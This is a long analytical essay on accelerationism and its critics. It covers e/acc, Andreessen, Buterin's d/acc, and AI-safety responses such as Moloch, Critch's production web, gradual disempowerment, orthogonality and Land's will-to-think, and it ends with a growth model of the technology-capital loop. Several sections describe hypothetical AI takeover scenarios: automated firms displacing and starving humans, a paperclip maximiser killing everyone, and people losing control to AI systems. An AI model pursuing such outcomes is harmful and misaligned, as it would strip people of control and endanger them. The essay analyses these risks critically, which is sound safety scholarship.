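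Defenders of e/acc can supply that reason. Verdon and bayeslord want growth partly to preserve life and intelligence, and they warn that a civilisation trying to stand still will fail. On this reading, physics describes the conditions for survival, and people supply the desire to survive. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* adds that Verdon believes a world with less consciousness has less value. He resents the accusation that Verdon would not mind if AI killed everyone.

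This reply fills the gap in the argument, but the argument now depends mostly on the value judgement. Someone who wants as much consciousness as possible might still prefer slow and careful development if fast development could end in disaster. Thermodynamics has little to do with what the commenter calls the main disagreement, which is whether markets have an "inherently aligning" effect on AI, meaning that competition would give AI systems aims that suit people.

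Verdon and bayeslord also say that people needn't worry about intelligent machines that lack consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They assume, without offering evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence is high enough. If an unconscious machine could do the same work as a conscious one with less electricity, companies would have good reason to buy it.

The effective accelerationists Beff Jezos and Bayeslord stay closer to Land than Andreessen does. They have no particular loyalty to biological life and think that intelligence will have to leave it behind to reach the stars. Andreessen lists both among his "patron saints", but he expects humans always to remain the masters of technology. Someone who wants faster AI this year can agree with all four, even though the four expect very different long-term outcomes.

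### Monopoly, regulation and who benefits

Andreessen and the founders of e/acc both argue that a central authority cannot know enough to direct technology. Andreessen relies on Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord add that information loses accuracy as it travels up a hierarchy. They think that even a government that watched everybody would fail, because officials can reason only with models simple enough for humans to understand. They favor many "network states" that compete for members and money, which resembles Yarvin's patchwork.

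These arguments also count against very large companies. The head of a frontier laboratory decides which research gets compute, much as a planning official decides which factory gets steel. Competition can correct the laboratory's mistakes only if the laboratory has rivals.

Andreessen names monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators, as enemies. He trusts markets to prevent monopolies, so he has no remedy for one that the market itself produces. If a model costs $10 billion to train and can serve the whole world, two companies that each train one will spend $20 billion on what a single company could do for $10 billion. Competition might then end with one winner. Breaking it up would require the state, but Andreessen lists "statism" as an enemy too. His figure of 2 per cent also depends on competitors copying an invention and lowering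 its price, and a lasting monopoly could keep a much larger share of the value.

His own answer is to support small companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. They have a point, because many rules cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. A $5 million safety report would be a minor expense for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but it would ruin a start-up with ten employees.

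The two men also make their living by investing in start-ups, as critics have pointed out. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* argues that governments and users should be involved in decisions about technology, and that leaving those decisions to markets favours venture capitalists like Andreessen. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) adds that he overlooks harms that have no price, and that pollution and inequality fall mostly on people who lack his fortune of about $1.8 billion. Verdon also has an interest, since his company Extropic raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on the same branch of physics as his philosophy, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a sympathetic account of the movement.

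None of this shows that the doctrine is false, since people can profit from a claim that is true. But their financial interest is a reason to seek an independent assessment, especially when a doctrine tells investors that what makes them rich also saves lives.

Andreessen's political influence is harder to reconcile with what he has written. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (Spider's Web, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that his firm and its two founders have given over $115 million in the current American election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. It also cites a Bloomberg report in which a former official said that the firm's chief lobbyist could in practice veto proposals to regulate AI, which the White House denies. If the official is right, Andreessen has come close to achieving the regulatory capture he opposes. The donations also suggest that he thinks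 governments can affect the pace of AI.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, responded to Andreessen's manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agrees that technology can make the future much better than the present. But he thinks its direction matters as well as its speed, and that companies will not find the right direction just by maximising profit.

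Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that people should speed up some technologies more than others. In *d/acc*, he calls for more technology that makes defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority (Buterin, 2025). He thinks these aims support each other because, where attack is easy, people either live in constant danger or accept a ruler who promises to protect them.

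He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the disease dies out. An epidemic is a positive feedback loop, and the cheap devices bring its gain below 1 without a lockdown order.

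Buterin compares d/acc with versions that lack one of its parts. Without defence, it resembles a decentralised e/acc and leaves people exposed to attack. Without decentralisation, it gives power to a central authority that can make dangerous mistakes. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and anyone who secretly breaks an agreement to slow down gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked so far against the spread of nuclear weapons, but he does not expect it to work forever.

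Profit will not fund all the defences Buterin wants. A company can sell a vaccine, but it has trouble making money from a design that any laboratory may use for free. He therefore wants new ways to fund public goods, which benefit many people but are hard to sell. He accepts that technology keeps advancing, but denies that the loop between technology and profit will produce enough protection against the dangers it creates.

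He is most troubled by the objection from AI-safety writers that very powerful AI may arrive before the defences are ready. He offers two stopgaps. One is legal liability for harm, which could fall on the users and developers of AI and even on the owners of computers that an AI takes over. The other, for an emergency, is a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that stopped working unless three international bodies all approved its use every week. They could only approve all the machines or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

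This emergency switch is hard to reconcile with decentralisation, since three organisations could shut down most of the AI industry. Buterin replies that they could not favour anyone, and that the switch would do little harm until someone used it. He would also exempt consumer computers. Whoever controlled the three organisations would still have great power, and a government might threaten to stop the approvals unless its demands were met.

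It is also hard to say which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds software flaws can help a bank repair them or a thief exploit them. It gives defenders an advantage only if they get it first or act faster than attackers. Buterin's proposal can help a funder choose between work on air filters and work on new viruses, but it gives less guidance on a general AI model that can serve both attackers and defenders.

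### Accelerationists after the calls for a slower pace

In May 2026 Andreessen was still making the manifesto's case. On Joe Rogan's podcast he described AI as a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought, Spider's Web reports. By then he sat on the president's council on science and technology. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. In *KI in den USA*, Brühl judged that fear of AI had become mainstream. He saw this as a success for effective altruism over accelerationism, effective altruism being a philosophy concerned with how best to protect humanity.

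Some people argued for a slower pace on accelerationist grounds. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A company that releases a dangerous model and then spends a year repairing the damage might have gone faster by waiting three months. If so, someone can accept the endorsement claim and still want laboratories to slow down today.

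Others made the accelerationists' argument against cartels. The investor Michael Burry called the proposed slowdown self-serving because it would protect the leading companies just as competitors were catching up, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own work if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but shouldn't ask regulators for special treatment. "You guys are the frontier", he told them. If he is right that they could agree to stop, the autonomy claim does not hold for those companies as a group.

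Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent testing but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiated among themselves. His distinction usefully separates the question of whether AI is dangerous from the question of who should set the limits, since companies may profit from a slowdown that is also necessary.

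Buterin moved further towards slowing AI development. On 8 November 2026, days after people in ten American states voted on local data-centre measures, he wrote that a slowdown in building ever larger data centres was probably good. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) gives his reasons. Better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years what larger ones could do in two, the delay would give people time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks, and each year of delay to AI would set science back by much less than a year. In 2025 he had reserved large cuts in compute for an emergency, but he now supported slower growth in ordinary times.

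His argument also applies to the loop itself, because AI can keep improving with less investment if better algorithms can replace bigger data centres. In that case, a limit on construction would delay the acceleration without ending it.

But Buterin does not trust the leading laboratories alone to use that time. In an essay from around the start of December, he criticised "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would build up a lead, press for a worldwide halt and share the benefits later. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his fear that such a race would centralise decisions and increase mistrust. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), the essay was a reply to Scott Alexander and recommends wider access to open-weight models and international oversight. Wider access would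 also give attackers better tools, so his plan depends on defenders making better use of them.

The versions of the thesis now stand as follows on the four claims.

| Version | Feedback | Self-sustaining | Autonomy | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | Yes | Yes, while states remain rivals | Yes, for capital's sake |
| Left accelerationism | Mostly | Not under capitalism | No | Only under collective control |
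| Techno-optimism | Yes | Yes, unless governments obstruct it | No | Yes |
| e/acc | Yes | Yes | Partly: regulation can slow it but not steer it accurately | Yes |
| d/acc | Yes | Progress continues, but profit neglects defence | No, though a halt cannot last | Only for defensive, decentralising technology |

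## How AI-safety writers responded

AI-safety writers study how advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. Several have read Land closely and agree with much of his description. They accept that competition drives investment in better technology and that better technology intensifies the competition. Like Land, and unlike Andreessen, they think the process could continue without humans. But most of them think people could still change its course, and they regard the outcome Land looks forward to as a disaster.

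### Moloch

In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", Scott Alexander asks why societies keep arrangements that everyone in them hates. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce either rule. All the citizens, including the leaders, would like to stop, but they continue because whoever stops first will be killed.

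Alexander calls such a situation a multipolar trap, where "multipolar" means that power is divided among many parties. He names the force behind these traps Moloch, after an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He does not think Moloch exists. He personifies the economic system, which Land treats as an intelligence, to show how little anyone controls it.

One of his examples is a lake shared by fish farms, whose waste pollutes the water. Suppose there are 1,000 farms, and each farm's waste does $1 of damage a month to every farm, including its own. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer buys one, each pays $300 and avoids $1,000 of damage. But a farmer who buys a filter alone pays $300 and saves herself only $1, so the lake stays polluted even if all the farmers want clean water.

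Other traps work by elimination. A clothing manufacturer may want to pay his workers more, but if he does and his rivals don't, he has to raise his prices and goes bankrupt, leaving only the manufacturers who paid less. Alexander thinks any value can disappear this way once somebody gains an advantage by giving it up. The others must then give it up too, and they all end up in the same relative position as before.

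Alexander explains why markets often treat people much better than this. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia can't let its coffee get too bad, because Americans would stop buying it, and it can't cut wages too far, because its workers would leave. Customers and workers are protected as long as the plantation needs them. Customers lose that protection if the plantation finds a poisonous pesticide they don't know about. Workers lose much of it if a baby boom produces five applicants for every job, and all of it if a robot can pick coffee more cheaply.

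Spare resources, the limits of the human body and coordination also restrain competition. Alexander expects technology to weaken all of these except perhaps coordination, which it can also improve. The fish farmers, for example, could coordinate through a law that makes everyone buy a filter. He therefore accepts the autonomy claim for each farmer but not for the farmers as a group. But governments can fall into traps of their own, because a country that restrains its companies may lose business or even a war to one that does not.

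Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. It claims that niceness would win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. A rough test using the fish farms suggests that this much kindness would solve some traps but not others. If a farmer values a dollar lost by a neighbour at 5 cents of her own money, a filter is worth $1 to her for her own benefit and about $50 for the benefit to the other 999 farmers. She would buy it for $40 but not for $300.

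Kindness can also spread. A scientist who praises careful colleagues and criticises careless ones makes care a little more rewarding, without waiting for the whole profession to agree. This works less well when competition is so fierce that careful people lose their jobs before the custom catches on. A company with comfortable profits can act on scruples that would ruin one close to bankruptcy.

### Alexander's answer to Land

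Land uses the name "Gnon", a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God", for whatever decides which societies survive. In Alexander's account, Land wants people to conform to it. Alexander agrees that a society which ignores cause and effect will probably decline, but he denies that conforming would make anyone safe. He argues that competition has favoured some things people value, such as prosperity, only because they happened to be useful, and that it will eliminate them when they become a handicap, however obedient people have been. Alexander thinks Land understood almost everything about the process except that a very powerful process may not be worth serving.

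Some people would be content to see humans disappear if something more intelligent took their place. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the new intelligence could have nearly all of the reachable universe and humans could keep a small part, such as our own galaxy. Alexander replies that unrestrained competition would rule out even this, because a competitor that left a galaxy unused would lose to one that took it.

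This is a good argument against the endorsement claim because it should trouble even people who admire machine intelligence. Someone who cares a little about humans and very much about intelligence would accept Bostrom's compromise at once. But the compromise requires someone with enough control to make the bargain and keep it, and Land hopes capital will escape that control.

### The ascended economy

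Alexander returned to Land's ideas in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), which he describes as "inspired by" Land. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, increasing its profit each time. Later an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy might grow quickly and even spread to other planets without serving anyone.

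In the simplest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. They could keep trading even if no human wanted either product. Whether they grow depends on the loop gain, which is the amount of steel a robot yields for each tonne it contains. If a robot containing one tonne of steel mines enough ore to make three before it wears out, each generation of robots can be three times as large as the last. If it yields only 0.8 tonnes, the two companies shrink until they disappear. Real robots would also need electricity, spare parts and computer chips, so a closed loop would have to include a large part of the economy.

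Alexander himself doubts that such a loop would form. The first companies sold to people, later companies sold to those companies, and so on. Any chain of sales should therefore end with a human customer, and any chain of ownership with a human shareholder. Nobody has much reason to pay for a loop that never reaches a human. It might form by accident, though, if a hundred companies stood between a mine and the nearest human and each slightly misunderstood what the next one wanted. If each passed on 99 per cent of the original purpose, about 37 per cent would survive a hundred steps. At 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would. These figures hold only if nobody corrects the errors, and customers who receive the wrong goods usually complain.

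A reader of Slate Star Codex replied that consumers are much harder to replace than managers. Even if AI made nearly everyone's work worthless, a few million very rich people would still own the first AI systems and want things from them. He added that the economy can move only as fast as humans put AI in charge, which gives people time to choose something else. This is a fair objection to the autonomy claim, but it offers little reassurance to people outside that small group of owners.

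Alexander also thinks automated companies would be hard to regulate. If a government banned Uber, a programmer could release a ride-hailing app that took payment in Bitcoin and rented its own computers. The government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the app it would have to arrest the drivers and passengers. A frontier laboratory is easier to regulate at present because it needs very large data centres, which a government can find.

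He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably emerge in a laboratory before anybody could build an economy around it. The ascended economy describes what he thought would happen if AI improved more slowly.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch filled in the steps of such a slow change with stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine is the cause. One is about what he calls the production web.

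One scenario begins with software that advises managers on how to make more money. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and more and more companies let it take over, even as chief executive. These companies can negotiate and react faster than the rest. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and electricity come to trade mostly with one another. New factories can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, a few 3D printers and power. Eventually these companies can supply each other with everything they need.

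To see why automation would spread from one company to the next, suppose an automated builder needs steel beams. One mill's human sales staff take two days to answer, while another mill's software answers in a second and suggests a lighter design, so the builder buys from the second mill. That mill in turn prefers a mine and a power company that can keep up with it. The slower mill has to automate or close. Each company only picks the supplier that suits it best, without wanting to exclude people, but after a few years a mill run by humans can't find suppliers or customers willing to wait for it.

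In Critch's story, the companies pursue a mix of profit, size and market share that their software learned from human managers. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. People see what is happening, but by then they depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it hardly matters who carries out each part. If the owner of the automated mill has doubts and closes it, the builder buys from a third mill. This comes close to Land's autonomy claim, but Critch wants researchers to learn how to make such processes safe, which would be pointless if nobody could alter them. His account is also more useful than Land's for deciding where to intervene, because it suggests that a rule applying to every mill might help even though persuading a single owner will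 not.

One critic of the story considers a company whose AI faithfully serves its shareholders. Such a company could automate everything, trade within the web and be as efficient as its rivals. Its profits would go to humans, so it is hard to see when it would turn against them.

An automated company might not turn against its own shareholders, but it could still harm other people. A mill run perfectly in its owners' interests may drain a river that farmers downstream rely on. Its owners may suffer too if a hundred such mills each take a little of the water. Governments can prevent this by limiting how much water each mill may take. Automation alone is therefore not enough to cause these harms. Either the AI systems must also have the wrong aims, or people must fail to make and enforce rules for systems that have the right ones.

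### Gradual disempowerment

People might fail to make those rules because automation would already have weakened their influence over governments. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors develop this idea in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

States and companies serve people partly because people can control them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. People who can withhold their labour, taxes or consent can bargain even where they have few formal rights. If a ruler mistreats a whole army, it may refuse to fight for him. If machines do the fighting, the administration and most of the paid work, people lose this kind of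 bargaining power.

Kulveit and his co-authors see feedback between the economy, politics and culture, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others. A company that no longer needs many workers may have more money to spend on lobbying, and the laws it obtains may make further automation easier. If AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, it can affect what voters regard as normal. Land, by contrast, treats politics mainly as something that slows the economy down.

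Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), makes a similar argument about the United States. He is a lawyer and programmer who helps represent plaintiffs suing AI companies, so he has an interest in the matter. His central claim is that citizens who lose economic relevance also lose political relevance. He points out that in 2023 the federal government got 48 per cent of its revenue from income taxes and another 36 per cent from payroll taxes. If AI put 30 per cent of workers out of work, revenue would fall just as the government had to support many more people.

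The government could make up the loss by taxing AI companies. That might solve the financial problem but make the political one worse, because the state would depend on a few companies for money that used to come from more than a hundred million workers. Governments that live on oil revenue face a similar temptation to neglect their citizens, though not all give in. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they are in place early enough.

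Butterick also answers the techno-optimists, quoting the promises in Andreessen's manifesto to make everyone rich and to make physical goods "as cheap as pencils". He does not believe that everyone will own a yacht. His more important point is that AI could corrode democracy even if it raised living standards for some time. People may receive plenty of cheap goods and still lose their say in what happens next. Andreessen's figures on who benefits from new technology measure what people get, so they do not show what people could refuse.

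One objection to the whole argument is that people would keep their legal rights. Shareholders would still own the companies, and voters could still dismiss the government. If they disliked what AI was doing, they could order it to stop.

Kulveit and his co-authors answer that formal control can outlast real control. Laws work only if institutions apply them, and those institutions would rely more and more on AI. Owners who insisted on making decisions themselves would also lose ground to competitors. A parallel is the British monarch's assent, which a bill still needs to become law but which no monarch has refused since 1708. But that power faded over generations, while shareholders and voters use theirs all the time. Anyone arguing that they will lose it has to explain why they would not notice and react.

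Another objection is that people would have loyal AI advisers, much cleverer than themselves, who would warn them before it was too late. But good advice does not get anybody out of a multipolar trap. An honest adviser would tell the fish farmer that a filter costs her $300 and saves her $1, and would tell the owner of the slow steel mill to automate. Kulveit and his co-authors therefore think that making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough.

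AI advisers could also help people negotiate, check whether others keep their promises and design laws that are hard to evade. If they are as good at this as they are at business, the traps may become easier to escape. Much depends on whether these uses develop faster than commercial ones, which companies will pay for more readily. Kulveit and his co-authors also reject the autonomy claim. They do not claim that disempowerment is inevitable, and they propose measuring how much influence people still have and strengthening it while that is still possible.

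### Whether intelligence has a goal of its own

All these writers assume, following Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an AI system could be extremely capable and still pursue something worthless. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph. In his best-known example, from 2003, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources and kills everyone because that yields more paperclips. Its intelligence makes it better at pursuing this goal without leading it to question whether paperclips matter.

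Land thinks that an AI devoted to making paperclips would be too stupid to be dangerous. He argues that advanced intelligence has to work on itself, and that a mind that examines everything else will also examine its own goals. He points out that evolution shaped humans to spread their genes, yet they found other things to do, and he expects an AI to outgrow paperclips in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI-safety research, uses the same fact about evolution to show how hard it is to give an AI lasting goals. Humans did outgrow the purpose that evolution selected them for, but they took up music, religion and football as well as science. The example is better evidence that goals can change unpredictably than that they end up where Land expects.

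Land's most careful argument starts from a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the usual version, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die. The example is meant to illustrate the claim that an intelligent agent protects its present goals. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically, in ways he could understand only after taking it.

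Land calls the desire to take this pill the "will-to-think". In his view, anyone who refuses it must trust something else more than intelligence to guide them to do the right thing. He considers that position self-contradictory, because people need intelligence even to decide what else to trust. He also considers it hopeless in practice, because people who take the pill will win against those who don't.

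The computer scientist Wei Dai objects that Gandhi has more than two choices. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to damage his values. He could first try to work out what values are and what it would mean to preserve or subvert them. He could also study which methods of thinking tend to lead to correct conclusions in philosophy. All of these involve thinking harder, so a person can have the will-to-think and still refuse the pill.

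Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety research organisation, replied that the pill is unrealistic but that Land still has a point. She argued that thinking makes people wiser and changes their values along the way, even if they only set out to understand what values are. Wei Dai answered that this is not certain, because some people study the question, conclude that there are no moral facts to discover, and keep the values they had.

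Land's thought experiment about Gandhi and the pill does not distinguish between two ways a person can change her mind. She might come to see that an argument is right, or a side effect might change her desires. Someone who trusts intelligence has reason to welcome the first kind of change but not the second. Gandhi cannot tell in advance which he will get, so his refusal may show only that he doubts the pill.

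A defender of Land offered a simpler argument. He compared a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human, and noted that curiosity and the desire for complexity increase with intelligence. The pattern is real, but all of these except the thermostat are animals that evolved on Earth, where curiosity helped them find food and avoid danger. An AI that engineers train for one purpose has a different history. Clever humans also use their intelligence for many purposes, including chess and fraud.

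### Taylor's middle position

In a 2024 review of Land's book *Xenosystems*, Taylor argues that both Bostrom and Land are wrong. She bases this on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard account of rational preference. Suppose somebody prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. They start with an apple and pay a cent to exchange it for a cherry, another cent to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for an apple. They have an apple again but are three cents poorer. Economists call this a money pump.

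Finding and removing every such inconsistency takes a lot of computation, so Taylor expects more intelligent agents to have more consistent preferences. Goals and intelligence are therefore not entirely independent, and Bostrom's picture of them as two separate axes is misleading. But consistency does not determine an agent's goals, since somebody who always ranks apples first is as safe from the money pump as somebody who always ranks cherries first. Taylor concludes that Land is also wrong to think that greater intelligence leads to a single goal.

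Her argument weakens Bostrom's picture more than his warning. An AI that consistently wants only paperclips passes her test. She sees no good reason to think something close to it is impossible, although she doubts engineers could easily build one whose goal stayed fixed.

Taylor has more sympathy for Land than most safety writers do. She thinks people's present values are too vague to apply to a very different future, much as a rabbit has no opinion on how to arrange the stars. In her view, people would need to think for a long time to work out what they want, and freezing their current opinions would be foolish. This is a good reason for humans to reflect on their values, but it does not show that they should let a machine with other values take over, since their own reflection might lead them to values the machine does not share.

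Taylor also predicts that a friendly AI and a paperclip maker would agree about a great deal for roughly the first million years. Both would want to turn much of the Earth into computers, capture the sun's energy and send probes across the galaxy. She describes their disagreement over what to build in the end as one about luxuries in the distant future, but it would matter sooner to people alive at the start. She suggests that the friendly AI might move humans into a simulation, while a paperclip maker would have no reason to keep them in any form.

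### Why shared sub-goals do not prove Land right

The agreement Taylor expects comes from what safety writers call convergent sub-goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain resources, protect themselves and become more capable, because these things help with almost any goal. Land goes further, writing that such drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that any advanced intelligence can therefore really want only growth and self-improvement.

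Pursuing the same sub-goals does not imply having the same final goals. A children's hospital and a casino both want more money, and their plans might look similar for the first few years, but they spend the money for different purposes. Bostrom accepts both convergent sub-goals and the orthogonality thesis.

Land answers that every final goal in nature began as a means that grew out of proportion. People probably enjoy sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but they now enjoy it for its own sake, and many keep enjoying it when it harms them. If a means can turn into an independent goal, evolution has produced many real purposes besides survival and growth, and AI training might produce others.

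He could also fall back on his point that competition favours whoever reinvests the most, which would leave little room for music or paperclips. This is a better argument, but it is about which agents survive when they have rivals, rather than what goals an intelligent agent would have. It fails if one agent wins so completely that it can use its resources as it likes.

### Many competitors or a single winner

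Bostrom calls a decision-maker with no effective rival a singleton. Examples would be a world government or an AI more powerful than everyone else combined. Alexander thinks a singleton could end the competition that he says threatens human values. If AI systems can design better ones very quickly, the first to get ahead might stay ahead permanently. If that AI shared human values, it could act as what he calls a gardener for the whole universe. He does not think a single well-run country could end that competition, because its rivals would eventually overtake it.

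A singleton escapes every multipolar trap because it has no competitors. One owner of all 1,000 fish farms would pay $300 for each filter and save $1,000. But the same owner could also fill in the lake, and nobody could stop him. When there are many competitors, people have to worry about what competition rewards, even if every competitor is decent, and the production web is an example of this danger. Under a singleton they have to worry about one agent's aims instead, and the paperclip maker is the standard example of how those could go wrong.

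Alexander compares the gardener to an ideal monarch who is above all competition because he has already won it. Readers objected that no king has ever been in that position, because kings need generals, officials and tax collectors, who can replace them. This dependence limits even dictators, but it protects people less if machines take over those jobs. Kulveit and his co-authors expect automation to remove rulers' need for supporters.

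Taylor points out that competition between states, which Land favours, may itself lead to a singleton. Suppose one state became so good at learning that it could predict which policies would succeed elsewhere and copy them at once. Its residents would gain nothing by leaving, and it would have the advantages of size, so it would no longer have to compete.

Slow AI progress helps a great deal if the danger is a single AI going wrong, because people have time to notice the fault and correct it. It helps less against something like the production web, where people may understand the problem for years and still be unable to act together. Competition therefore accounts for more of the remaining danger when AI develops slowly.

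A few large laboratories don't exactly match either picture, but their small number should make some traps easier to escape. In the fish-farm example, each farm's waste does $1,000 of damage, shared equally among all the farms. With four farms, a $300 filter saves its owner only $250 and isn't worth buying, but with three it saves her $333, so she will buy one without any law or agreement.

The fish-farming example works only because all the damage falls on the fish farmers. Suppose a laboratory releases an unsafe model that does $1 billion of damage, and 99 per cent of it falls on the public. If three laboratories share the rest equally, the one responsible loses about $3 million. It would not pay $4 million to prevent the accident, although prevention would save everyone together $1 billion. Reducing the number of laboratories from a hundred to three does little to strengthen the incentive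 to prevent accidents, and making the laboratory pay for the harm it causes would do much more.

The possibility of a singleton can also make competition between a few laboratories fiercer than in ordinary business. A fish farmer who falls behind this year can recover next year, but if a laboratory's leaders believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will stay ahead forever, they may think they must come first. They might then take risks that none of them would take in a market with a hundred lasting competitors. The belief can have this effect even if it is wrong.

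The technology itself may also be why there are so few frontier developers. Butterick cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which was so productive that Californian growers without one could not compete, and so expensive that only large growers could buy it. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. Winner described science, invention and profit as reinforcing one another, which is close to the feedback claim, but he did not think the result was beyond human control. The harvester came from the University of California, where people could have chosen a different design or none at all. In his view, such choices are easiest before a technology spreads and become much harder once people have spent money on it and arranged their lives around it.

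## When a loop of technology and capital sustains itself

Land and his critics argue about whether anyone can control the loop between technology and capital, but none of them calculates whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. Economists study that question with growth models, small sets of equations that describe how output, capital and technology change together.

### A model of the loop

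Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set out such a model in 2019. A simplified version has three equations:

- Output: Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)
- Capital: K' = sY − δK
- Technology: A' = θ·A^(1−β)·K^λ

Y is everything the economy produces in a year. It depends on capital K (such as machines, buildings and data centres), labour L and the level of technology A. If A doubles, the same workers and machines produce twice as much. The exponent α (alpha) means that 1 per cent more capital raises output by about α per cent. Because α is below 1, each extra machine adds less than the one before. L is constant in this version, so population growth cannot drive the loop from outside.

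In the second equation, K' is the change in capital per year. Society invests a share s of its output, and a share δ (delta) of its capital wears out. Suppose s is 20 per cent and δ is 5 per cent. An economy with an output of $100 and capital of $250 then invests $20, loses $12.50 to wear and ends the year with capital of $257.50.

The third equation describes research, where A' is the yearly change in technology. Research uses capital, such as laboratory equipment and compute. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly research responds to capital. At λ = 1, doubling capital doubles the amount of research. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At β = 3, when technology doubles, the next 1 per cent improvement takes eight times as much research. θ (theta) sets how productive research is overall, and includes the work of a fixed number of human researchers.

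These equations have feedback built in, since technology raises output and therefore investment, while capital speeds up research. The model can therefore only show whether the feedback sustains itself, not whether it exists.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose technology improves by 1 per cent and then stays at its new level. Output rises, so investment rises, and capital grows until yearly investment only replaces what wears out, which means sY = δK. Substituting the output equation and solving for K shows that capital is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one third, 1 per cent better technology eventually brings 1.5 per cent more capital.

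Dividing the research equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, A'/A = θ·K^λ/A^β. More capital raises this rate, and more advanced technology lowers it because the easier ideas have gone. Replacing K with A^(1/(1−α)) shows which effect is stronger:

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ/(1−α) is larger than β, the exponent is positive and every improvement in technology speeds up growth. If λ/(1−α) is smaller than β, every improvement slows growth, and if the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate.

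This short derivation assumes that capital always has time to catch up with technology. A full proof has to follow both as they change. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the proof that Aghion and colleagues published, but correcting it did not change the condition. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a correct proof, and *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) presents another, written by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

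That last proof also expresses the condition as a loop gain. A 1 per cent improvement in technology raises capital by 1/(1−α) per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capital eventually leaves technology λ/β per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The gain is the product of these two effects, λ/((1−α)β), and growth accelerates without limit when the gain exceeds 1.

Above that threshold, the model's doublings of technology come faster and faster, like the thresholds in Land's *Meltdown*, until output becomes infinite on a particular date. Land gave no mechanism for this acceleration, but the model does. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equations must become inaccurate before that date. They are more useful for showing whether growth speeds up than for predicting when it ends.

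### How quickly ideas become harder to find

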